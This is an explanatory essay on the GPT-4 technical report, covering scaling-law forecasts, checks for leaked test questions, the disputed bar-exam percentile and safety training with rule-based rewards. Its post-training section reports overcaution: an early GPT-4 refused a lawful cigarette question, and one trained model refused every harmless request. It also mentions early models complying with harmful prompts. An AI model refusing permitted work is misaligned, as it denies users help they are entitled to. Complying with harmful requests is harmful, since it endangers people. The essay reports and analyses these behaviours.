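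Hard problems also complicate the fit, because a small model that never solves a problem has an estimated pass rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every included model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them.

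The published chart covers the 23 problems in the third easiest bucket, which is 14 per cent of HumanEval. Six equal buckets would hold about 25 problems each, so either the buckets were unequal or a couple of problems didn't meet the condition of being solved at least once. GPT-4's point again lies close to the line. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other five buckets were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

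OpenAI does not give the size or cause of that miss. It may be less serious than it sounds, because small differences between high pass rates look large on this scale. If OpenAI had predicted 98 per cent and GPT-4 had scored 95, the quantity in the formula would have been about two and a half times its predicted value. The lack of an irreducible term could also explain the miss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, note that benchmarks contain ambiguous and wrongly labelled questions, so the best achievable score may be below 100 per cent. A formula whose predictions approach 100 per cent would therefore overshoot soonest on the easy problems.

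### A task on which the trend reversed

After the two successes, OpenAI described a case that nobody would have forecast from small models. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. In one of these tasks, hindsight neglect, the model reads about a bet and its outcome and must say whether the person was right to take it. If someone pays £10 for a 5 per cent chance of winning £20 and wins, the bet was still a bad one, but a model that judges by the outcome will answer that the person was right.

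Among OpenAI's earlier models, accuracy on this task fell as the models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" presents the result as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict, and notes that other researchers had recently found a similar reversal.

The chart is weaker evidence about scale than the two forecasts, though, because three of its models, ada, babbage and curie, were products OpenAI sold through its API rather than small runs made with GPT-4's methods. They may differ from GPT-4 in data and post-training as well as size, and any of these differences could have caused the reversal.

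Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though this is uncommon. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) lists 11 such tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize and 12 of the 204 in BIG-bench, and reports the same pattern for 7.7 per cent of problems from standard benchmarks. It attributes the pattern in those benchmark problems to larger models overthinking, which depended on the prompt. If that is right, larger models sometimes score worse because of how they are prompted, even though they have the ability to solve the problem.

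### What OpenAI left out

An engineer who wanted to check or reuse the forecasts would lack most of what a scientific paper on scaling laws normally contains:

- the fitted constants a, b, c, α and k
- the number of small runs, and the parameters and training tokens of each
- error bars on the points, the fitted lines and the predictions
- the plots for the other five HumanEval buckets
- any forecasts of other tests that failed, or that OpenAI made and didn't report.

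The constants would be of little use without the details of the runs, because they depend on choices such as how parameters are counted. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) refitted a well-known loss law from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, after adding or subtracting a fixed number from every model's parameter count. Researchers make a similar change when they include or exclude the parameters that represent the vocabulary. The exponent for model size moved from 0.20 to 0.48 and the irreducible loss from 1.57 to 1.90, although the law's main practical advice still held despite sizable errors.

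Without these details, the charts can't show that OpenAI made a forecast at all, because a line drawn after the results were known would look the same as one drawn before. The reader has to trust OpenAI's dates. OpenAI's admission about the easiest bucket makes that trust more reasonable, since a company that wanted only to impress could have left it out. If the dates are right, OpenAI could predict its own model's loss on one body of code, and its pass rate on one group of problems, closely enough that the error is hard to see on a chart.

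The most serious gap is that the report doesn't disclose whether OpenAI made other forecasts that failed. Plotting only the best-looking of five good buckets would matter little. But if OpenAI had also tried to forecast twenty other benchmarks and missed on most of them, readers would think quite differently of "predictable scaling". The report claims success only for "some aspects" of performance, which is accurate but too vague to rule this out.

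A scaling law based on training compute also doesn't cover the assistant customers used. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift test results substantially while pre-training compute stays the same.

### Why most test scores are harder to forecast

Neither of the two quantities OpenAI forecast involves a list of wrong answers, though most of its headline results do. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a tester turns a model's probabilities into a score on a multiple-choice test. The tester compares the probability the model gives the right answer with the probabilities it gives the other listed answers, and marks the question correct if the right answer has the highest probability.

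Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.05 and 0.06. The larger model has a much lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher must also predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change, which ordinary scaling laws for loss don't cover.

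The team measured the effect on five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When the team compared that probability with those of the other listed answers, the share fell to 40 per cent, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead, which accounts for the model's confidence, did not restore the correlation.

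MMLU and many of the exams in the report use multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI published no forecasts for any of them. OpenAI did not claim to have known in advance that GPT-4 would do well on the bar exam, although the section on predictable scaling is easy to misread that way.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, results got worse, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The pattern could also vary between laboratories. Results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one laboratory's models but followed a predictable trend in another's. The two experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

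That 39 per cent is not a success rate for forecasts like OpenAI's, however, because HumanEval requires a model to write its own solution and none of the 46 tasks did. Some of the irregularity may also come from the formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network that learns from the records of earlier training runs. On 66 tasks, this reduced the average error in predicted accuracy from 3.56 to 1.99 per cent.

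Researchers disagree about how well a loss forecast predicts ability. In their work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues assume that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they are trained on the same data. The 2025 study of 46 tasks found that the link between loss and capability can weaken or reverse when the data differ. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with small models made by the same methodology, presumably on similar data. Its loss forecast was therefore probably a fair guide to GPT-4's overall capability, though OpenAI couldn't use it to predict which particular abilities would appear.

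### Attempts to repeat the coding forecast

Several groups have since made similar forecasts and published more detail than OpenAI did about how they made them. Hu and colleagues, who called theirs the first open attempt, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted a law very close to OpenAI's to twelve benchmarks, using models of up to 17 billion parameters. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) applied a law modelled on OpenAI's to the results of Pythia, a family of open models, on two sets of maths problems. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast for a model with 405 billion parameters, the only one of these forecasts at a scale comparable to GPT-4's.

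| Forecast | Largest run in the fit, as a share of the target's compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss on code | 1/10,000 | Close to the line; no figure for the error |
| OpenAI, 23 HumanEval problems | 1/1,000 | Close to the line; no figure for the error |
| Hu and colleagues, HumanEval | About 1/2.6 | Errors from 0.05 to 21 per cent of the true pass rate, depending on training data and method |
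| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | As little as 1/6.7 | Average error of 2.0 percentage points; 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, GSM8K | Varied | Reliable only when the fit included runs of about 1/100 or more |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, ARC Challenge | 1/3,800 in the first step; older and larger models in the second | Slight underestimate |

Most of the open forecasts extrapolate across a much smaller range of compute than OpenAI's. Hu and colleagues increased training tokens in proportion to model size, so the step from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters raised compute by a factor of only about 2.6. On an ordinary test, a small model that very rarely solves a problem scores zero and looks no better than one half its size. Hu and colleagues added a way to measure these tiny pass rates. They let the model try a problem up to 100,000 times, until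 it succeeded once or twice, then divided the successes by the attempts.

Hu and colleagues' results also show how much a single published success can leave out. Their abstract quotes the 0.05 per cent error, which came from one HumanEval forecast that fitted each problem separately. The same method's forecasts were 3 per cent too high on HumanEval for models with a different data mix, and 19 per cent too high on a task of guessing film titles from emoji. Hu and colleagues published all of these numbers, whereas OpenAI's report plots results for one bucket and describes the others in a sentence.

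They also found tasks that didn't fit the law. On five of eight puzzles that ask a model to follow unusual patterns, performance improved faster and faster as the models grew. The other three had too few usable measurements. The law evidently doesn't hold for every kind of task, even if it holds for all the problems in HumanEval, as OpenAI had suggested.

The Pythia experiment is the closest thing to a test of OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation, and the law did not forecast reliably over that range. For either one or a hundred attempts per problem, forecasts became reliable only when the fit included runs within about a factor of 100 of the target. With a single attempt per problem, the fitted irreducible term on GSM8K was about 2, which would cap the pass rate at e^−2, or 14 per cent, regardless of compute. But GPT-4 scored 92 per cent, helped somewhat by the GSM8K training questions in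 its pre-training data.

This does not refute OpenAI's result, because the methods differed. The Pythia team drew its problems at random, while OpenAI kept only those that its small models could sometimes solve and grouped them by difficulty. The Pythia team also used snapshots from unfinished training runs instead of finished models. When it based the law on the probability a model gives to a correct worked solution, the fitted constants stayed stable over a wider range of compute, about five orders of magnitude, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall.

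Grouping by difficulty matters because averaging many problems together can produce a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model attempts each problem repeatedly. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem in one try, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.5, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.1 per cent. Yet for whole sets of problems, researchers had found that the negative log of the average success rate falls much more slowly, as a power law in k.

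A tail of very hard problems explains the power law. If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.001 per attempt, it still has a 37 per cent chance of failing all of a thousand attempts. As the number of attempts grows, the easy problems get solved and the remaining failures come from ever harder ones. The team proved that a power law appears if the distribution of success rates across problems itself follows a power law near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. Their data included an exception that fits the theory. One version of Llama 3 complied with every harmful prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no tail of very hard prompts and showed no power law.

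That finding concerns attempts rather than training compute, so it doesn't directly explain OpenAI's line, but it shows that a law for a whole test need not describe any single problem in it. OpenAI's formula has a similar weakness, because if every problem followed its own power law in compute, with its own exponent, the average would not be a power law. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the average would gradually flatten, as Hu and colleagues proved for a sum of the same form. A straight-line forecast would then be too optimistic, as OpenAI's was for the easiest bucket. Sorting problems by difficulty reduces the bend by keeping the exponents within each bucket closer together.

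Meta's forecast for Llama 3, which predicted a score on a multiple-choice test, comes nearest to OpenAI's in ambition. Meta first used training runs of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations to predict the log probability that the 405-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would give to correct answers on ARC Challenge. It then converted that log probability into a test score with an S-shaped curve, fitted to both the small runs and Llama 2 models, which were trained with far more compute. Only the first step was a long-range forecast from small runs alone, since the Llama 2 models supplied points near the upper end of the curve.

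Meta published the compute figures and the model's size, so readers can work out how far it extrapolated. Like OpenAI, it showed only one benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues argue against the two-step method because errors from each step build up, and in their experiments a direct law extrapolated better. They tested it on extrapolations of less than a factor of seven, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better over a factor of several thousand.

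Research has also begun to address hard problems like the 15 that OpenAI left out. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes giving small models hints until they begin to succeed, then fitting one formula that predicts performance from both compute and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero gives the forecast for the original test. In one comparison, a standard scaling law's forecast was 13 percentage points too low, and including runs of up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Tests this difficult remain the least explored, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods had not been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

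### The plan to register predictions

OpenAI planned to refine its forecasting methods and register predictions for various capabilities before it began training large models, and it hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives safety as the reason, since a developer that knows roughly what a model will be able to do can prepare for it.

Registration would answer the doubts about dates and unreported failures only if outsiders could see the register. OpenAI didn't say where it had registered its HumanEval predictions, and it didn't promise to publish later ones. It could register predictions as planned for years without anyone outside the company being able to tell. A company can make its forecasts checkable while keeping its methods secret. Before training starts, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast, which is a short code computed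 from the file, and then release the file after training. Anyone can then confirm that the forecast hasn't changed, and rivals learn nothing until the file is released.

The choice of capabilities matters as much as the dates. Coding problems suited OpenAI because a computer can mark them and small models occasionally solve them. Sutskever's example of a dangerous capability was running a biological laboratory. Small models would fail at that every time, and OpenAI's 2023 formula can't use a pass rate of zero.

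## Exam and benchmark scores and the checks for leaked questions

OpenAI published no forecasts of GPT-4's exam results, but it featured the results prominently at the launch. The GPT-4 technical report lists 34 exams and contests written for people, from the bar exam to sommelier theory exams, and seven benchmarks written for language models. OpenAI kept the training data secret, so readers can't search it for the test questions. OpenAI did its own search for leaked questions, and outsiders have since tested both its method and some of its scores.

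### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on official past papers that were publicly available, or on practice papers from study guides it bought. For most multiple-choice exams, staff refined the prompts on one paper, then ran GPT-4 once on a second paper for the final score.

Each multiple-choice prompt began with several solved questions in a similar format, with explanations. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question and chose a letter. It had one attempt at each free-response question. Contractors who had experience grading similar essays scored the responses in which writing quality counted, and OpenAI graded the more technical ones against official rubrics. Where a free-response question included a diagram, staff described it in words, so those answers are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 reads images.

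OpenAI converted the marks into exam scores using the published rules or the closest approximation it could find. On the GRE, the American test for entry to graduate school, a section score is 130 plus 40 times the share of right answers. GPT-4 got 82.5 per cent of the quantitative questions right, which gives 130 + 33 = 163. OpenAI then looked up the percentile for 163 among human candidates, which is about the 80th. Percentiles are less precise for AP exams, which American secondary pupils take for college credit, because the grades are whole numbers from 1 to 5. About 14 per cent of Art History candidates get a 5, so GPT-4's 5 could be anywhere from the 86th percentile to the 100th.

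Codeforces, a programming contest website, gives competitors a rating that rises and falls with their results. OpenAI simulated 10 recent contests of about six problems each, allowed GPT-4 ten attempts per problem, and calculated the rating at which it would settle. GPT-4 solved no problems in about half of the simulations, which gave it a rating of zero in those and pulled its average down to 392. Its highest rating from a single contest was about 1,300.

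The scores come from several versions of GPT-4. OpenAI used a version saved on 16 December 2022 for a biology olympiad exam, an unfinished version from 23 February 2023 for the free-response questions, and one from 1 March for the multiple-choice questions. A single AP grade can therefore combine answers from two versions. OpenAI used the base model for the seven benchmarks. It considered these differences unimportant because the base and post-trained models did about equally well on multiple-choice exams.

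### The spread of the scores

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 (about 10th) |
| LSAT, for entry to law school | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 (43rd to 59th) | 1 (0 to 7th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th to 22nd) | 2 (8th to 22nd) |
| Codeforces rating | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |
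| MMLU, questions in 57 subjects | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval, Python problems | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| GSM-8K, grade-school maths | 92.0% | 57.1% |

GPT-4 did well on most exams that test knowledge with short answers. It did badly at writing about literature and inventing algorithms, and its essay grades were no better than GPT-3.5's. Short tests also gave some odd results. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American maths contest for younger pupils, but 60 on the harder AMC 12. GPT-3.5 beat it on the AMC 10 by 6 points, the value of one correct answer.

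GPT-4 outscored every earlier language model on the seven benchmarks. It scored below a specially trained system only on DROP, a reading test, with 80.9 against 88.4. These scores are now dated, because as of late 2026 the strongest models score so close to the maximum on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM-8K that these tests hardly distinguish them.

### How the contamination check worked

If test questions are in the training data, a model may answer from memory. Achiam and colleagues describe this procedure for finding them:

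1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the test question and the training text, leaving only letters and digits.
2. Pick three random stretches of 50 characters from the question, or use the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Search the training text for each stretch. If any of them appears, count the question as contaminated.
4. Score the model again without the contaminated questions.

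For the exams, OpenAI published the lower of the scores with and without the flagged questions. On SAT Math, for example, GPT-4 got 710 on the full paper and 700 without those questions, so the main table gives 700.

This procedure finds exact copies but easily misses a paraphrase. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, reworded a GSM-8K question about a woman named Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. One sentence in the original begins "She eats three for breakfast every morning and bakes muffins", from which the check could take this stretch of 50 characters:

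`Sheeatsthreeforbreakfasteverymorningandbakesmuffin`

In the reworded version, Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal". With the spaces removed, the longest stretch the two versions share is only 20 characters ("muffinsforherfriends"), so the check can't flag the paraphrase, whichever stretches it picks. But a model that has memorised the paraphrase and its answer can give the correct answer to the original, 18.

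The check can also miss a partial copy. Suppose a web page reproduces 200 consecutive characters of a 500-character question. Each of the three random 50-character stretches has about a one-in-three chance of falling inside the copied part, so the check will miss the copy about 29 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues trained Meta's open models on reworded test questions to find out how much paraphrases could matter. The models in the table have 13 billion parameters.

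| Test | Before training on reworded questions | After | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| GSM-8K | 28.7% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% | 67.0% |

The same model also scored 80.9 per cent after training on a Chinese translation of MMLU. But these were deliberate attempts to cheat, and in the MMLU experiments the models went through the reworded questions 16 times. A stray paraphrase would more likely have appeared in GPT-4's training data once or a few times, among an enormous amount of other text. The experiments show that a leak can evade string matching and still raise a score greatly, but not that this happened to GPT-4.

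Better methods existed, but none was simple. Yang and colleagues searched for training passages similar in meaning to test questions, then had a language model judge whether each was a disguised copy. They found overlaps with 8 to 18 per cent of HumanEval in two public collections of training data. Searching by meaning alone requires someone to decide how similar is too similar, and a poor choice produces many false alarms or misses.

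### What the check found

OpenAI published the results for each exam, which lets a reader compare GPT-4's performance on flagged and clean questions.

| Test | Share flagged | Score on clean questions | Score on flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 39% | 83.6% | 64.1% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 88.5% | 71.4% |
| Medical self-assessment | 19% | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| AP English Language, multiple choice | 53% | 47.6% | 58.3% |
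| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 82% | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| HumanEval | 25% | 65.6% | About 71% (calculated from the other figures) |

GPT-4 scored almost 20 points lower on the LSAT questions flagged as possibly leaked than on the rest. It should have scored higher on them if leaks had inflated its results. On other exams, it sometimes did better on the flagged questions and sometimes worse, and OpenAI concluded that leaked questions had little effect on the scores overall.

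The LSAT result is weaker evidence than it looks that leaked questions made little difference to GPT-4's scores, because the flagged questions may have been harder than the rest. If they were, GPT-4 might have scored only 50 per cent on them without having seen them, and the leaks would then have helped it considerably. The medical questions are better evidence. About 200 of the 1,080 were flagged, and GPT-4 did about equally well on the flagged and unflagged questions.

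OpenAI's table also makes the size of these differences harder to see. Its caption defines the "degradation" column as the clean score minus the flagged score. For the LSAT that would be 19.5 points, but the column gives 10.01 per cent, which is the relative change from the overall score (76.0 per cent) to the clean score. This comparison makes the gap look smaller because the overall score already includes the clean questions.

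Some flagged questions were probably not leaks. OpenAI took its AP free-response questions from the 2022 exams, and GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. The check still flagged all three English Literature questions and all three English Language questions, most likely because these exams quote published passages that were already on the web. It searched for the question and its context but not the answer, so a copy of a quoted poem was enough to flag a question about it.

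For most benchmarks, OpenAI searched its training data for only 1,000 randomly chosen questions. It flagged about 0.6 per cent of those from MMLU, 1 per cent from GSM-8K and 21 per cent from DROP. These percentages depend heavily on the method. Yang and colleagues note that when Meta analysed Llama 2's training data, it classed over 10 per cent of MMLU's test questions as highly contaminated.

OpenAI did not search the RLHF data for exam questions, arguing that this data was far smaller than the pre-training data and so unlikely to contain any particular question. That argument is reasonable for the exams but less reassuring for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, because GPT-4's large improvement on that test came after RLHF. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't checked the RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions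 either.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

While checking for leaked questions, OpenAI found that BIG-bench questions had accidentally entered the training set, and it left that benchmark out of its results. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) notes that every BIG-bench file contains a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to exclude the file. Either OpenAI did not filter out files with this string before training, or the copies it collected had lost it.

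OpenAI deliberately added questions from the training sets of GSM-8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems, to GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. These questions made up a tiny fraction of the training text, and OpenAI held some back, so GPT-4 may or may not have seen any particular one. OpenAI recommended treating the GSM-8K score as something between a test of general ability and the result of training specifically for that benchmark.

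The benchmark table in the GPT-4 technical report lists step-by-step reasoning for GPT-4 on GSM-8K but not for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4's 35-point gain may partly reflect a better prompt. The table has no score for the MATH benchmark.

For at least one benchmark, the HellaSwag test of everyday common sense, OpenAI took the extra step of keeping the validation questions out of training. GPT-4 scored 95.6 per cent on those questions and 95.3 per cent on a separate, secret set, so leaks are unlikely to explain the result.

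### The bar exam and the 90th percentile

An outside team of lawyers and computer scientists gave an early version of GPT-4 the bar exam, the qualifying exam for American lawyers. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that it got 75.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with a human average of 68 per cent, and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written tasks. The two parts are worth 200 points each, and the team put GPT-4's total at about 297, one point below OpenAI's figure. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

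OpenAI's substring search flagged none of the questions. That result is easy to believe for the written half, because its questions date from July 2022, later than most of GPT-4's training data. The multiple-choice paper used official questions from earlier exams, which anyone can buy, so the claim of no contamination there depends on the search.

The percentile is harder to defend. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could not find a source for OpenAI's figure. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. But an early draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned a chart from a recent exam, and an Illinois chart from February 2019 puts 300 points at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for instance, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers.

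| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th | About 95th | About 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez had to estimate the distribution of scores for first-time candidates. They average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the examiners scale the written half to match, so he took the average total to be 287.6. He worked out the spread of scores from New York's pass rate, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the average, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and on that curve 62 per cent of first-time candidates score lower. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed all scores under 270. His abstract gives the 48th percentile for this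 group, but his results table gives the 45th. The 45th fits his method better, because another of his tables puts a score of 300 at the 48th.

The estimate for first-timers assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that New York's candidates are typical. The July figure doesn't need either assumption, but it comes from one state's exam in 2018. Both are more than 20 points below the percentile OpenAI claimed. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. Their own paper, however, is mainly about whether GPT-4 passed rather than its percentile.

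Martínez also questioned the marks for the written half. The graders were lawyers without training in marking bar exams, and they compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guidelines. The sample answers came from candidates who passed, but Maryland doesn't publish their marks. The team later had independent lawyers grade some answers without knowing who wrote them, and the new marks matched or exceeded the originals. This gives some support to the original marks, though these lawyers apparently had no official guidelines either.

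He did reproduce the multiple-choice score, averaging 75.6 per cent over 50 runs, almost exactly the original result. The score was 70.9 per cent with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5 per cent with a prompt that included worked examples, a difference of about 14 points on the exam's 200-point scale.

The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam stands, because it would be false only if the graders had given the written half at least 28 points too many. Its reported score in the top 10 per cent is accurate only in comparison with people who took the exam in February, a restriction OpenAI did not mention.

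### Programming problems from before and after the cutoff

Codeforces problems have publication dates, so researchers can test for memorisation without seeing the training data. GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021, though OpenAI included a small amount of later data, so the model is unlikely to have memorised problems published after that month. Soon after the launch, the engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

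In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the right contest, although it had no internet access. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised at least some of the problems.

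Roberts and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and measured the share of each problem's tests that GPT-4's program passed. If GPT-4 was recalling solutions, it should have done better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only on those published before the cutoff.

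After allowing for difficulty, the study found that each step up a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5 per cent for problems published before its training cutoff. For problems published after the cutoff, the effect was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, the same step raised the odds by 47.8 per cent for puzzles from before the cutoff, and GPT-4 solved none of the roughly 70 later puzzles.

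Comparing problems by date alone can mislead, because newer problems may also be harder. Roberts and colleagues found, for example, that test inputs were longer after the cutoff, and they acknowledge that other, unmeasured differences could have affected the results. The GitHub comparison is more convincing because the problems it compares are from the same period.

Memorization did not inflate the report's Codeforces rating, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, because OpenAI used recent contests. The poor rating of 392 is probably one of the report's more trustworthy numbers. The tests suggest that GPT-4's scores on other old, widely copied questions partly reflect memorization, but most exams lack the dated questions needed to measure how much.

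### Whether memory explains GPT-4's lead

GPT-4's lead over earlier models is too large for leaks to explain easily. If it were no better at MMLU than the best previous model, which scored 70.7 per cent, but answered every leaked question correctly, a leak of 10 per cent of the test would have added only about 3 points. To bring its score up to 86.4 per cent, about 54 per cent of the test would have had to leak. OpenAI's check flagged 0.6 per cent, so it would have had to miss nearly ninety disguised copies for every exact copy it found.

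In the Codeforces study, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at every level of difficulty, on problems from both before and after the cutoff. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was a large advance on its predecessor therefore still holds, even if some individual scores are a few points too high.

### Exams as a measure of professional ability

OpenAI also claimed "human-level performance" on most of the professional and academic exams. This fairly describes the scores, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that such exams don't measure the same thing in a model as in a person. A law graduate who passes has usually learned to reason about cases and can apply that skill at work, whereas a model has probably been trained on many similar questions and may pass with much shallower reasoning. The bar exam in particular rewards knowledge of the subject, which language models are best at, more than the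 practical skills of a lawyer.

The critics' argument would hold even if OpenAI had removed every leaked question, because the remaining ones would still resemble questions in the training data more than a lawyer's work. They recommended studying professionals who use the model in their jobs. The bar exam results partly support their argument, because GPT-4 ranked far lower on the written tasks, which are closer to legal practice, than on multiple choice. But people who pass exams also vary widely in how well they do the job, and neither OpenAI nor its critics had compared GPT-4 with practising lawyers on real legal work.

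## Training the model to refuse and to comply

Exam scores don't measure whether a model will help someone build a bomb. OpenAI shaped how GPT-4 responds to such requests mostly in post-training. It disclosed more about this stage than about pre-training, including a technique in which one copy of GPT-4 graded another copy's answers.

### Two opposite faults in ordinary RLHF

Labellers, the contractors who rank answers for RLHF, have to guess what OpenAI wants when its written instructions don't cover a case, and the reward model learns their guesses. Achiam and colleagues trace two faults to gaps in the instructions. After RLHF, the model still answered some harmful requests, and it refused some harmless ones or hedged too much.

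An early version of GPT-4 outlined the steps when asked how to make a bomb. An early version also refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that it couldn't help anyone obtain "illegal or harmful products", though cigarettes are legal. A later version refused to answer the bomb question and suggested discount shops for the cigarettes. OpenAI warns that answers to the cigarette question vary.

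*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a later OpenAI paper, describes how such faults arose in the team's experiments. Some labellers who ranked answers to messages about self-harm favoured those with the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. In another experiment, the trained model refused every harmless request in the test set. The team had told labellers to collect varied answers but hadn't specified how often a harmless request should come with a badly rated refusal. Only a third of harmless requests came with one, so the reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. This gap had such a large effect even though safety examples made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data.

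### How a rule-based reward model works

OpenAI's remedy for GPT-4 was an extra set of safety-related training prompts and a rule-based reward model (RBRM), which is GPT-4 with instructions to classify another model's output. OpenAI calls the classifier "zero-shot", meaning that its instructions include no worked examples. It takes three inputs:

1. the user's prompt, which is optional
2. the output of the model in training
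3. a rubric written by people, such as a multiple-choice question about the output.

The classifier picks one of the options in the rubric. OpenAI's simplified example has four:

- (a) a refusal in the desired style
- (b) a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- (c) disallowed content
- (d) a safe answer that isn't a refusal.

OpenAI sorts the training prompts beforehand, so the classifier doesn't have to determine whether a request is harmful. It can then reward the model for refusing requests for harmful content and for not refusing prompts that OpenAI knows to be safe, where a refusal can lose points.

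The table uses invented numbers to show the effect. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives high scores to detailed answers, even ones that would help a burglar, and slightly higher scores to cautious answers about tobacco than to direct ones. The RBRM adds 2 points for the class OpenAI wants most, subtracts 2 for the class it wants least, and adds 0 for a badly written refusal.

| Prompt | Output | Class | Reward model | RBRM | Total |
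|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I break into my neighbour's house? | Instructions for picking the lock | (c) | 2.0 | −2 | 0.0 |
| How do I break into my neighbour's house? | A long lecture on respect for property | (b) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| How do I break into my neighbour's house? | A short apology and refusal | (a) | 0.5 | +2 | 2.5 |
| Where do I find cheap cigarettes? | A short apology and refusal | (a) | 1.2 | −2 | −0.8 |
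| Where do I find cheap cigarettes? | A list of discount shops | (d) | 1.0 | +2 | 3.0 |

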